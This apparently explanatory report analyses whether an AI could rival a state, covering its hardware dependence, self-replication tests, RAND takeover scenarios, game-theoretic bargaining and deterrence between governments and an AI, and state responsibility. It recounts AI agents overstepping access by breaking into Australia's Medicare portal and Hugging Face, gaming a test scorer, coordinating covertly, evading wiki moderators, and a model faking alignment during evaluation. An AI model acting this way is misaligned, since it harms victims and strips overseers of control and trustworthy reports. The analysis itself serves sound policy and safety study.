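An AI system needs electricity, cooling, buildings and spare parts, and losing some of these would harm it faster than losing others. Chips overheat within minutes if the cooling stops. If the grid operator cuts the power, backup generators can usually run a site for a few days before their fuel runs out. A shortage of spare parts would take months to do serious damage, and a lack of new chips would take years. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which rely on Dutch machines, so even a friendly host country could not supply everything the system needs.

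Large AI data centers need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed about 78% of the stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a site with 500,000 chips would have an interruption roughly every six minutes. Faults disrupt running copies of a model less than they disrupt training, because each fault stops only a few copies, and software can move the work to other machines, but someone eventually has to go in and replace the broken part.

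An AI system hosted in one country would be weaker than a small state in any contest with its host, even if the AI did more work than Estonia's population and could attack networks better than most governments. The host government controls the AI's power supply and can lawfully send police into the building that houses it. Small states also depend on outsiders, and Singapore imports nearly all the fuel for its power stations and more than 90% of its food. But Singapore can change suppliers, its people would go on living there if trade stopped, and a foreign army that invaded would be breaking international law.

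An AI system could gain power over its host country if the country depended on it too heavily to switch it off. If hospitals, payments and the power grid all ran on a single AI system, a shutdown would do serious harm, and the government might tolerate a good deal of disobedience first. A government can limit this dependence by keeping a second system and staff who can work without either system.

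An AI could also spread its copies across many countries so that no single government could stop it. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tested the necessary skills with 20 groups of tasks, which included obtaining money and computers, copying the model's own files out of a secure system, and starting new copies and keeping them running. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. *RepliBench* concluded that the models of early 2025 posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. Today's models are far more capable, so those failures are weak evidence of what models can do now.

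A dispersed AI would be hard to eliminate, but it would have to stay small to stay hidden, because running many copies takes a lot of hardware. Better models would not remove this physical limit. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. A leading AI chip of 2025 holds less than 200 gigabytes, so the model needs at least six chips, or in practice a server with eight. Such a server draws about as much power as a dozen American homes, which is easy to hide in a commercial data centre. But running the 250,000 copies in the low estimate would take between about 3,000 and 31,000 servers, depending on how many copies each chip could run. The servers' owners would probably notice, especially since paying customers are short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that demand for tokens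 is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Governments would be less able to stop a model from spreading if it were already public. Epoch AI finds that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by about four months. Nobody would need to steal an open model, and pressure on its developer would not remove copies already downloaded.

Robots could reduce an AI's need for people. If robots replaced failed servers, a data centre could run with fewer technicians, but it would still need electricity from outside and new chips from Taiwan. To be self-sufficient, an AI would need robots that could run power stations, mines and chip factories, and make more robots. Building such an industrial economy would take years and a lot of land, and the government that owned the land would see it happening. Paying people would be much easier, since a contractor who replaces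 a server doesn't need to know who ordered the work.

Analysts disagree about how useful AI's dependence on hardware is to governments. In 2023, Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI lacked the chokepoints that help governments control nuclear weapons, because companies of all sizes could get data and computing power. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) gave chip controls a large part in deciding who would lead. The later view fits the largest systems, which need hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, but the earlier one still applies to a model that fits on a single server.

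### Does intelligence turn into power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that better models lead quickly to power over the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A model can do very well in tests but have little power because nobody has given it money, permissions or control of machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory around electric power, which took nearly 40 years.

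Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to keep control as AI is adopted. They argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where errors can lose lives or money, and that a system would have to prove reliable in minor work before being trusted with important decisions. Meanwhile, people can limit what it may access, check its work and build in automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that this happens by itself, and they want policy to focus on preventing AI systems from gaining power.

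There are several good replies. Anthropic's jump from less than 1% to 26% in six months suggests that adoption can be quick where conditions suit it, although an AI company full of programmers is about the most favourable case possible. A network attack needs no adoption, because the victim does not have to install the AI or reorganise anything. And if a system behaves well in minor jobs in order to get a bigger one, its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it can be trusted.

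Competition could also make governments less patient. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants faced an imaginary national security crisis involving advanced AI. Those who thought the first country to develop it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Officials who share that belief might give an AI system authority before anyone has tested it properly.

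Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about money, territory and armed force, which an AI would have to get from people who already hold them. Their argument is weaker for cyber attacks, where a capable AI could do damage with little help from institutions. The argument also implies that if an AI gained a state's power, it would most likely be because people gave it that power, out of trust or haste.

### RAND's scenarios

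The 2025 report by Pavel and colleagues considers where that could lead. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. The researchers reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They arranged the scenarios by how many actors develop AGI and by who gains or loses power as a result.

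| Outcome | Several actors race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies share a lead and restrict rivals' access to chips | *The New '90s*: Washington directly controls AGI development and is more than a year ahead |
| Its adversaries gain | *Cold War 2*: China reaches parity with the United States, and both deploy autonomous weapons | *Authoritarian Advantage*: China spreads its influence through surveillance technology and investment |
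| Both sides lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and radicals | *The AGI Coup* |
| Development halts | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty that both powers quietly evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: war stops the leader |

*The AGI Coup* is the scenario in which AGI itself takes power. States also lose power in *The Wild Frontier*, where AI systems malfunction and some lie to their users, but most of that power passes to other human groups. The favourable scenarios assume that developers can make AGI reliable and keep its behaviour in line with human priorities. The researchers call this a significant assumption and say that uncontrollable AGI might be a large risk to the United States.

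Pavel and colleagues assumed from the start that AGI was possible and would transform the world, and they chose outcomes for their impact rather than their probability, so the scenarios are not evidence that a coup is likely. They also note that their interviewees were mainly AI experts, who may have paid more attention to the technology than to other influences on world politics.

Still, it makes sense that the coup belongs in the column with a single leader. An AI that escaped onto scattered servers would have to find its own electricity, chips and repair crews while staying hidden. One that took over from inside a leading national project would already have all of these, and a government would have been protecting it from everyone else. In *The New '90s*, a close partnership between Washington and American companies builds such a project, and it turns out well for the United States because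 the AI does what its owners want.

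## Could governments bargain with an AI or deter it as they do other states?

A government that could no longer easily switch off an AI system would have to fight it, deter it or bargain with it. Governments face the same choice with one another, and political scientists have a fairly precise theory of when bargaining fails.

### Why wars happen although both sides lose by them

The theory owes much to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asks why war keeps happening even though it harms both sides. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. Saying that a leader expected to gain more than he lost is not enough, because it doesn't explain why the two sides could not find terms that both preferred. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even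 chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The same reasoning works for an AI. Suppose one has escaped its company's control and holds a large data centre, and a government disputes how much of the centre's running time each should have. Count all of the running time as 1. Let *p* be the government's chance of winning a fight, and let *c*(G) and *c*(AI) be what the fight would cost each side, in the same units. By fighting, the government can expect *p* − *c*(G). The AI can expect 1 − *p* − *c*(AI), so it will accept any deal that leaves the government no more than *p* + *c*(AI). The bargaining range, meaning the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, is therefore a government share between

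*p* − *c*(G) and *p* + *c*(AI).

If *p* is 0.7 and each side's losses from fighting are 0.1, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. A deal that gives the government 0.7 leaves each side 0.1 better off than fighting. The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' losses, so a deal is possible whenever fighting causes losses. For an AI in a single building whose electricity the government controls, *p* is close to 1, and the AI could get at most a tenth of the running time.

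The result requires that neither side enjoys gambling. Fearon thinks this is a reasonable assumption about leaders who want to keep their territory and their jobs, but it is less obviously true of an AI. An AI that had no use for a small share might prefer a 30% chance of everything to a guaranteed 30% share.

Rational sides can still fight because of private information. Each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a motive to bluff, so talking may not settle who would win. Suppose the government puts its chance of winning at 0.7 while the AI puts its own at 0.6. The government now wants at least 0.6 of the running time and the AI wants at least 0.5, so no split satisfies both. This problem would be severe for an AI whose strength lay in cyber attacks. It could prove its strength by revealing the software flaws it meant to use, but engineers would then fix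 them.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between humans and AI. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. He concedes that this might leave both sides equally unsure, which would not cause a war. But he thinks they might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that many people will refuse to believe software could beat them. By Fearon's strict standard, these are limits or failures of reasoning rather than private information, but they could eliminate the bargaining range just as surely.

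Some stakes are also hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing cause of war, because money or concessions on other matters can usually compensate the side that gives way, as when the United States bought Alaska. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia families have used them to allocate construction contracts. Whether an AI continues to exist looks like an all-or-nothing question, but a government could offer to store the model's files instead of deleting them, or to let it run for a few hours a day. Even a lottery might work if each side could rely on the other to accept a loss, though that would be hard to achieve.

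### A deal that the AI will outgrow

A commitment problem arises when one side will later be strong enough to break a deal and cannot credibly promise not to. Fearon argues that this problem, rather than a rival's growth in itself, leads rational states into preventive war.

In a two-period version of the same dispute, both sides value the second period as much as the first. A fight in the first period decides who holds the data centre in both, and each side bears its costs of fighting in both, since wrecked power stations take time to rebuild. If the two sides make peace in the first period, they bargain again in the second, when the AI is stronger. The AI then leaves the government only what it could get by fighting at that point.

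| Government's choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Make peace, and its chance of winning falls to 0.2 | At most 1 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | At most 1.1 |
| Make peace, and its chance of winning falls to 0.4 | At most 1 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | At most 1.3 |

The break-even point is 0.3, so peace can hold if the government expects its chance of winning to fall only to 0.4. If it expects a fall to 0.2, it fights now, even if the AI offers it all the running time in the first period.

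The early fight is wasteful for both sides. It leaves the AI with 0.4 over the two periods, when peace would have given it 0.9. If the AI kept a promise to give the government 0.25 in the second period, peace would be worth 1.25 to the government and 0.75 to the AI, and both would prefer it to war. But once the second period arrives, the AI can offer 0.1 instead, and the government can do no better than accept. The example assumes that the AI sets the later terms. At a chance of 0.2, the second-period deals acceptable to both sides give the government between 0.1 and 0.3, and a government that could hold out for 0.3 would do better to wait.

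Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large shifts in power. Models improve as developers add data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He notes that rational sides can often bargain through a gradual shift, but that sudden jumps are more dangerous. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a jump. An AI that expected a preventive attack might also strike first, or hide how fast it was improving.

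Goldstein's main remedy is to limit the growth of AI capabilities, especially the use of AI to improve AI. But an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to increase its abilities, so the limit itself would be something to bargain over. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because a limited right to self-improvement is a limited shift in power. A compromise may be possible, however, because in the example a limited shift is compatible with peace as long as the government's chance of winning stays above 0.3. Somebody would still have to check that the AI was keeping to the limit.

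Acting early against an AI is also less harmful than acting early against a state. A preventive war kills people, and the attacker usually breaks international law. Preventive action against an AI may only require cutting off one building's electricity, if the government acts before hospitals and banks depend on the system.

### Could trade keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights of a company so that they have more to gain from peace. They consider AI systems that are too strong for people to control reliably but too weak to be sure of defeating them. Under present law, such a system belongs to a company, which can delete or retrain it and has good reason to if a replacement would serve the company better. If the system resisted, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side. An AI that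 could reason strategically would foresee this and have a motive to disable its owners and anyone likely to help them.

They model the situation as a game between "humans" and "AIs" in which each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AIs. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters in this first version.

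| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same holds for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, including ones in which each side would leave the other alone if it expected the same in return. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

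Protecting the AI from the worst outcomes, for instance by forbidding its owner to delete it, could keep it obedient, but the arrangement is fragile. In the paper's example, an AI with this protection gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, and humans keep 3,500 if it obeys. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could have by letting it pursue its own goals. The AI would also doubt that humans meant to maintain the protection, because they would have to give something up every day to do so.

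Contracts work differently because both sides gain from a trade. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each trade is worth 3 points to each side, so after 1,667 trades a side has earned more than the 5,000 points that a successful surprise attack would bring. A contract not to fight could not replace these trades, because a breach might leave no court to enforce it, whereas a court can handle a dispute over a vaccine. The AI would also need the right to own property, so that others could not seize its earnings, and the right to sue people who damaged it. These rights require some form of legal personhood, but not statehood.

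Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed to make peace worth more than attacking. This is true only if the traders are patient. If a side values each trade at *d* times the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), which exceeds the 5,000 payoff for attacking only when *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. An AI that made thousands of trades a day might be patient enough, but one that expected its owner to replace it next month probably wouldn't be. The game also fixes the payoff for attacking at 5,000 however much wealth the trades create, whereas a real attacker could wait until there was more to take.

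Goldstein also warns, in the paper on war, that some bargains themselves shift power. For example, whoever gets the high ground in a territorial settlement is stronger in the next dispute. Computing time is the natural thing to offer an AI, but it also makes the AI stronger. In the two-period example, suppose trade brings the government an extra 0.15 in the first period. Even if its later chance of winning is 0.2, peace is now worth up to 1.25, and the government has no reason to fight. But if the computing time it hands over lowers that chance to 0.1, peace is worth at most 1.15, and the government fights after all. Governments could reduce this effect by renting the AI computing time that expires instead of letting it own the machines.

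Studies of human conflict give the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which studies linking trade with peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. All of this evidence concerns people, so it may not apply to an AI that could expect to become a thousand times more capable than its trading partners.

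The AI might also want nothing that people can sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans own all the computers for now, and that human work could remain useful even to an AI that did everything better. Because of what economists call comparative advantage, such an AI would gain by doing what it did best and paying people to do the rest. They accept that the proposal fails if human labour loses its value to AIs. Comparative advantage shows that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that the trade would be worth more to the AI than the land and electricity that people use. The proposal is most convincing for an AI that still needs technicians, power stations and chip factories.

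### The AI as a negotiating partner

A negotiator needs to know whom an agreement will bind. Models of war treat a state as a single actor, which is an acceptable simplification because a government can usually order its army to stop shooting. Salib and Goldstein think this may barely be a simplification for AI, since copies that have identical goals and can coordinate act as one decision-maker. A government that doubted the copies would act together could ask all of them to leave a certain network alone for a week and check whether they did. Short ceasefires can similarly show whether a rebel leader controls his fighters.

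Goldstein suggests building AI systems on varied designs to make it harder for them to unite against people. This might make a revolt less likely, but then no single AI could make an agreement on behalf of the others. Humans are divided too. A company gains from shutting down an unsatisfactory system, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. If one government offered the system strict terms, a rival government could offer it shelter.

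An AI's aims may not last as long as an agreement it makes. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to crush them. They point out that such a promise may fail if the state later becomes strong enough to break it with little consequence, or if new leaders with different aims take office. They are writing about governments, but changing aims could be a much worse problem with an AI. Its developer, or a thief with a copy of its files, could alter its goals in a training run. The AI may also never have had stable aims, in which case what it agreed to would be a poor guide to what it did afterwards.

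Engineers could in principle make an AI's promises more reliable than a state's by training it to want to keep an agreement and then checking that the training had worked. They cannot yet check this with confidence. If they could train and check an AI against its will, they would have little need to bargain with it.

Developers can also copy an AI and test the copy in thousands of simulated crises, which no intelligence service can do with a foreign government. These tests are useful only if the AI behaves in them as it would in a real crisis. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, which then reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment shows that a model can hide its aims during testing, but it does not measure how often models acquire misaligned aims by accident.

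Reputation is also a less reliable constraint on AIs than on states, which find it harder to get new treaties after breaking one. AI companies replace their models often, and it is unclear whether a new version would consider itself bound by what an older one promised. Cooperation in Salib and Goldstein's game also requires that neither side know which round will be the last, but a model with a retirement date does know. It has nothing to lose by attacking in the final round, so humans have a reason to attack in the round before, and the AI in the round before that. A government could hold each version to its predecessor's agreements and reward it for keeping them, but this would influence the present version only if it cared what happened to its successor.

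### What could a government threaten?

Governments may also try to deter each other's AI projects, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models this contest between the United States and China. Deterring an AI itself means convincing it that an attack would leave it worse off than restraint. Salib and Goldstein think threats add nothing under present law, because a misaligned AI already expects humans to delete or retrain it, and no penalty could be worse. They are right about an AI that expects deletion whatever it does, but one that could otherwise expect to run for years has something to lose. To deter it, a government would have to persuade it that good behaviour would keep it running, which the AI might reasonably doubt.

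Nuclear powers have long threatened each other's cities. An AI has no population of its own to protect, and losing a few copies does it little harm if others survive, so a government would have to threaten something else to deter it.

| Threat | When it would matter to the AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off electricity or computing time | It runs in known data centres | People who rely on the system suffer too |
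| Delete every copy | It has long-term aims and no hidden backups | The government has to find all the copies |
| Retrain it | It cares about its present goals | It may resist retraining as hard as deletion |
| Seize its money | It needs to buy things | It may hold money abroad or under other names |
| Wreck a project it values | It has a definite project | The government has to know what the AI wants |

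The first threat is most believable against an AI that depends on one host country, but governments have the least need to deter such an AI.

Salib and Goldstein briefly raise a more drastic idea: a "dead hand" that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs after a successful takeover. They take the name from a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. Such a device would make victory worth less to the AI, but it would also endanger people, since a false alarm could destroy data centres that hospitals rely on. A capable AI would also try to disable the device before attacking.

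If deterrence failed, the two sides might still want to limit the fighting. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that enemies often stop at an obvious limit, such as a river or the first use of nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to stop there. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. A side that holds back while the other does not gets nothing, so each will hold back only if it expects the other to. Between states, sparing the enemy's civilians helps to protect one's own. An AI may have no civilians of its own to protect, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

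Goldstein suggests publishing a "price list" that pairs each human city with a cluster of AI computers to be bombed in retaliation, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposals. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could stop at its borders. Neither proposal is attractive. The AI could move its software out of a cluster before the bombs fell, which governments couldn't do with a city. A territory would give the AI its own land and supplies, removing one of the main advantages governments have over it.

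Governments can also deter an attack by making it likely to fail. They can repair software flaws quickly and maintain the backup systems and trained staff that limit a country's dependence on an AI, which would make an attack by it less effective. Governments can do this without knowing what the AI wants or how many copies of it exist, and without having its trust. These defenses also give them less reason to attack first. In the two-period example, a government that can keep its later chance of winning above 0.3 has no reason to attack early.

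## When an AI acts across a border on its own, which state answers for it?

Several governments have had to deal with AI agents that broke into computers without orders, though none has yet had to bargain with an AI. In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI, an American company, got into a restricted part of an Australian government website while looking for health statistics. Under present international law, probably no state is responsible for what the agent did, mainly because OpenAI is a private company. If a government had been running the agent, the lack of an order to break in would matter much less.

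### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, used an old statistics portal to publish totals on the use of medical services. The portal was separate from the systems that hold patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November.

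The agent was internal to OpenAI, lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and had been given the task of researching medical spending. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, got past the restrictions there and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything. OpenAI and the Australian documents both describe the task as a search for information, although Business Standard's *When AI agents go rogue* describes the agents as looking for weaknesses in systems.

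OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past runs. It did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

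Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September. He said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October by apologising, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had delayed because it wanted more facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public,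 and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. It had also told the government of New South Wales about another hack the week before, this time within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review and promised an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. It plans to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027. The police have not opened a criminal investigation and said nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

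### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was searching its old runs because of a much larger intrusion in July into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and meant each to work alone and without internet access.

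OpenAI gives its own account of the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

The agents turned an internal software store into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, nearly all of them copies of an unreleased research model. One agent handed out hundreds of jobs, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering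 with one another, though they still came into conflict over shared equipment. Some acted as recruiters and pressed agents that were nearly out of computing budget to run experiments likely to ruin the tasks those agents had been given.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data, all to get a better test score. Between 30% and 40% of the ExploitGym tasks may be impossible by the permitted method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers. But they had read about the test online and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and disqualify them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

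The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew they were acting outside their instructions. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues could check the number of agents involved by tracing a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The evidence on motives is weaker because they had to rely largely on summaries of the reasoning by GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had joined the attack.

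Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that activity was.

Other companies have made similar disclosures. Anthropic said on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three websites during tests. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report. In another case, reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents used a German-language programming wiki as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, and when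 moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a way to get around the deletions.

The Hugging Face attack was larger, but American courts can deal with it because one American company's agents attacked another American company. The Medicare attack in Australia raises a harder question for international law because the victim was a foreign government.

### When an act counts as a state's

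The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributed to it, meaning legally treated as its own, and breaks one of its international obligations. Four of the articles matter most here.

| Article | The act is the state's if | In the Medicare case | What would change the answer |
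|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One of its organs did it, such as a ministry or the army | OpenAI is a private company | A US agency runs the agent |
| 5 | Its law gave the actor governmental authority, which the actor was using | Researching health spending is ordinary business | US law authorises the company to carry out cyber operations |
| 8 | The actor followed its instructions or was under its direction or control | Nothing published suggests that US officials knew of the task | US officials choose the target |
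| 11 | It acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own | Nothing published suggests that Washington endorsed the breach | Washington defends the breach as its own policy |

Article 8 is hard to satisfy. In the *Nicaragua* case (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because the United States did not have effective control of the operations in which they took place. Regulating OpenAI or buying its products gives a state far less than effective control. The article also refers to a "person or group of persons", which an AI agent is not, so a lawyer would have to show that the state had directed the company.

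States rarely adopt an act as their own after the event, but the Court found that Iran had done so in the *Tehran Hostages* case (1980). Militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran without the state's direction. Iran's leaders then approved the seizure and kept the hostages to put pressure on Washington, and from then on the occupation was Iran's own act. The United States would not adopt the Medicare breach merely by failing to condemn it.

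The agent's independence would be a weak defence for a state that ran it. Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ or an authorised body still counts as the state's when it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The articles also do not generally require intent, though some particular obligations do. The example under Article 5 is plausible, since Just Security describes a new American programme for private companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. If a company in such a programme had government powers and its agent strayed into an Australian ministry while using them, the United States could not escape responsibility by saying the agent had gone beyond its orders. If the company was merely following the state's instructions under Article 8, the result is less certain and depends on whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission or clearly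 went beyond it.

Australia would also have to show that the act broke an obligation, and governments disagree about whether reading another state's files does so. France's defence ministry said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state might breach sovereignty. Britain has denied since 2018 that there is a specific rule of this kind for cyber operations. The Medicare breach would be a weak test case because it exposed little information and damaged no systems.

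### What the home state should have known

A state can also be responsible for failing to respond to someone else's act. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. States must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states. This rule is the source of due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm other states.

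The Court accepted indirect evidence that Albania knew about the mines, since a foreign victim can rarely investigate on another state's territory. Albania's control of the coast was not enough by itself to prove that it knew, but Albania had also kept a close watch on the channel, and nobody could have laid the mines without its lookouts noticing.

The same inference would be difficult to draw about Medicare. To stop the June breach, the United States would have had to know that an OpenAI agent was attacking the portal, and OpenAI did not find out until its later review. But ignorance became a weaker excuse over the summer. The FBI was alerted to the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI noticed it, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. After 21 July, anyone who read the news could know that OpenAI's agents were able to leave a test and attack outsiders.

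Australia might therefore have a better claim over the later New South Wales hack than over Medicare. OpenAI caught the hack with monitoring it had introduced since June, so it probably came after the July warnings. The United States could reply that knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that one is about to enter a particular system. In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the Court accepted awareness of a serious risk as enough, but it was applying a treaty duty to prevent genocide.

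Some governments doubt that due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace. Britain and Israel have said that state practice does not yet support such a rule. Australia's published position is that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and is able to end it. For a rogue agent, this could mean ordering the company to stop the run, preserving the records and warning the victim. To prevent further cases, a government could require companies to isolate risky tests and report escapes.

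The duty can give a state a reason not to require incident reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face case to argue for stronger rules on sharing information. A home state that adopts such rules will learn of more incidents and so have to act on more of them, while one that requires no reports can often truthfully say it did not know. The duty works properly only if it also covers incidents the state should have known about.

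Which state answers also depends on where the agent runs. A state's duty of due diligence mainly covers activity on its own territory. If an American company's agent runs in a data centre abroad, the host country might therefore have a duty, and it may know even less about the company's tests than the US government does.

### When nobody meant it to happen

Legal scholars have written far more about AI that states use themselves, especially in weapons, than about a private company's agent that crosses a border by accident. They worry that no individual may be accountable for a machine's mistake, but the state is still answerable when its army uses the machine, because the army is one of its organs. A private company is not usually answerable under international law for what its agent does. The company's home state did not direct the accidental crossing and may not have known of it. The agent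 has no legal personality, so neither a court nor a foreign ministry can hold it responsible.

The victim is left with national law, where the outcome is also uncertain. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* collects the views of several American law professors. Gabriel Weil says that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because the company would have to have been at least reckless. The professors consider a civil negligence claim more promising, and Calo expects later victims to have an easier time because companies can no longer claim that such an escape was unforeseeable.

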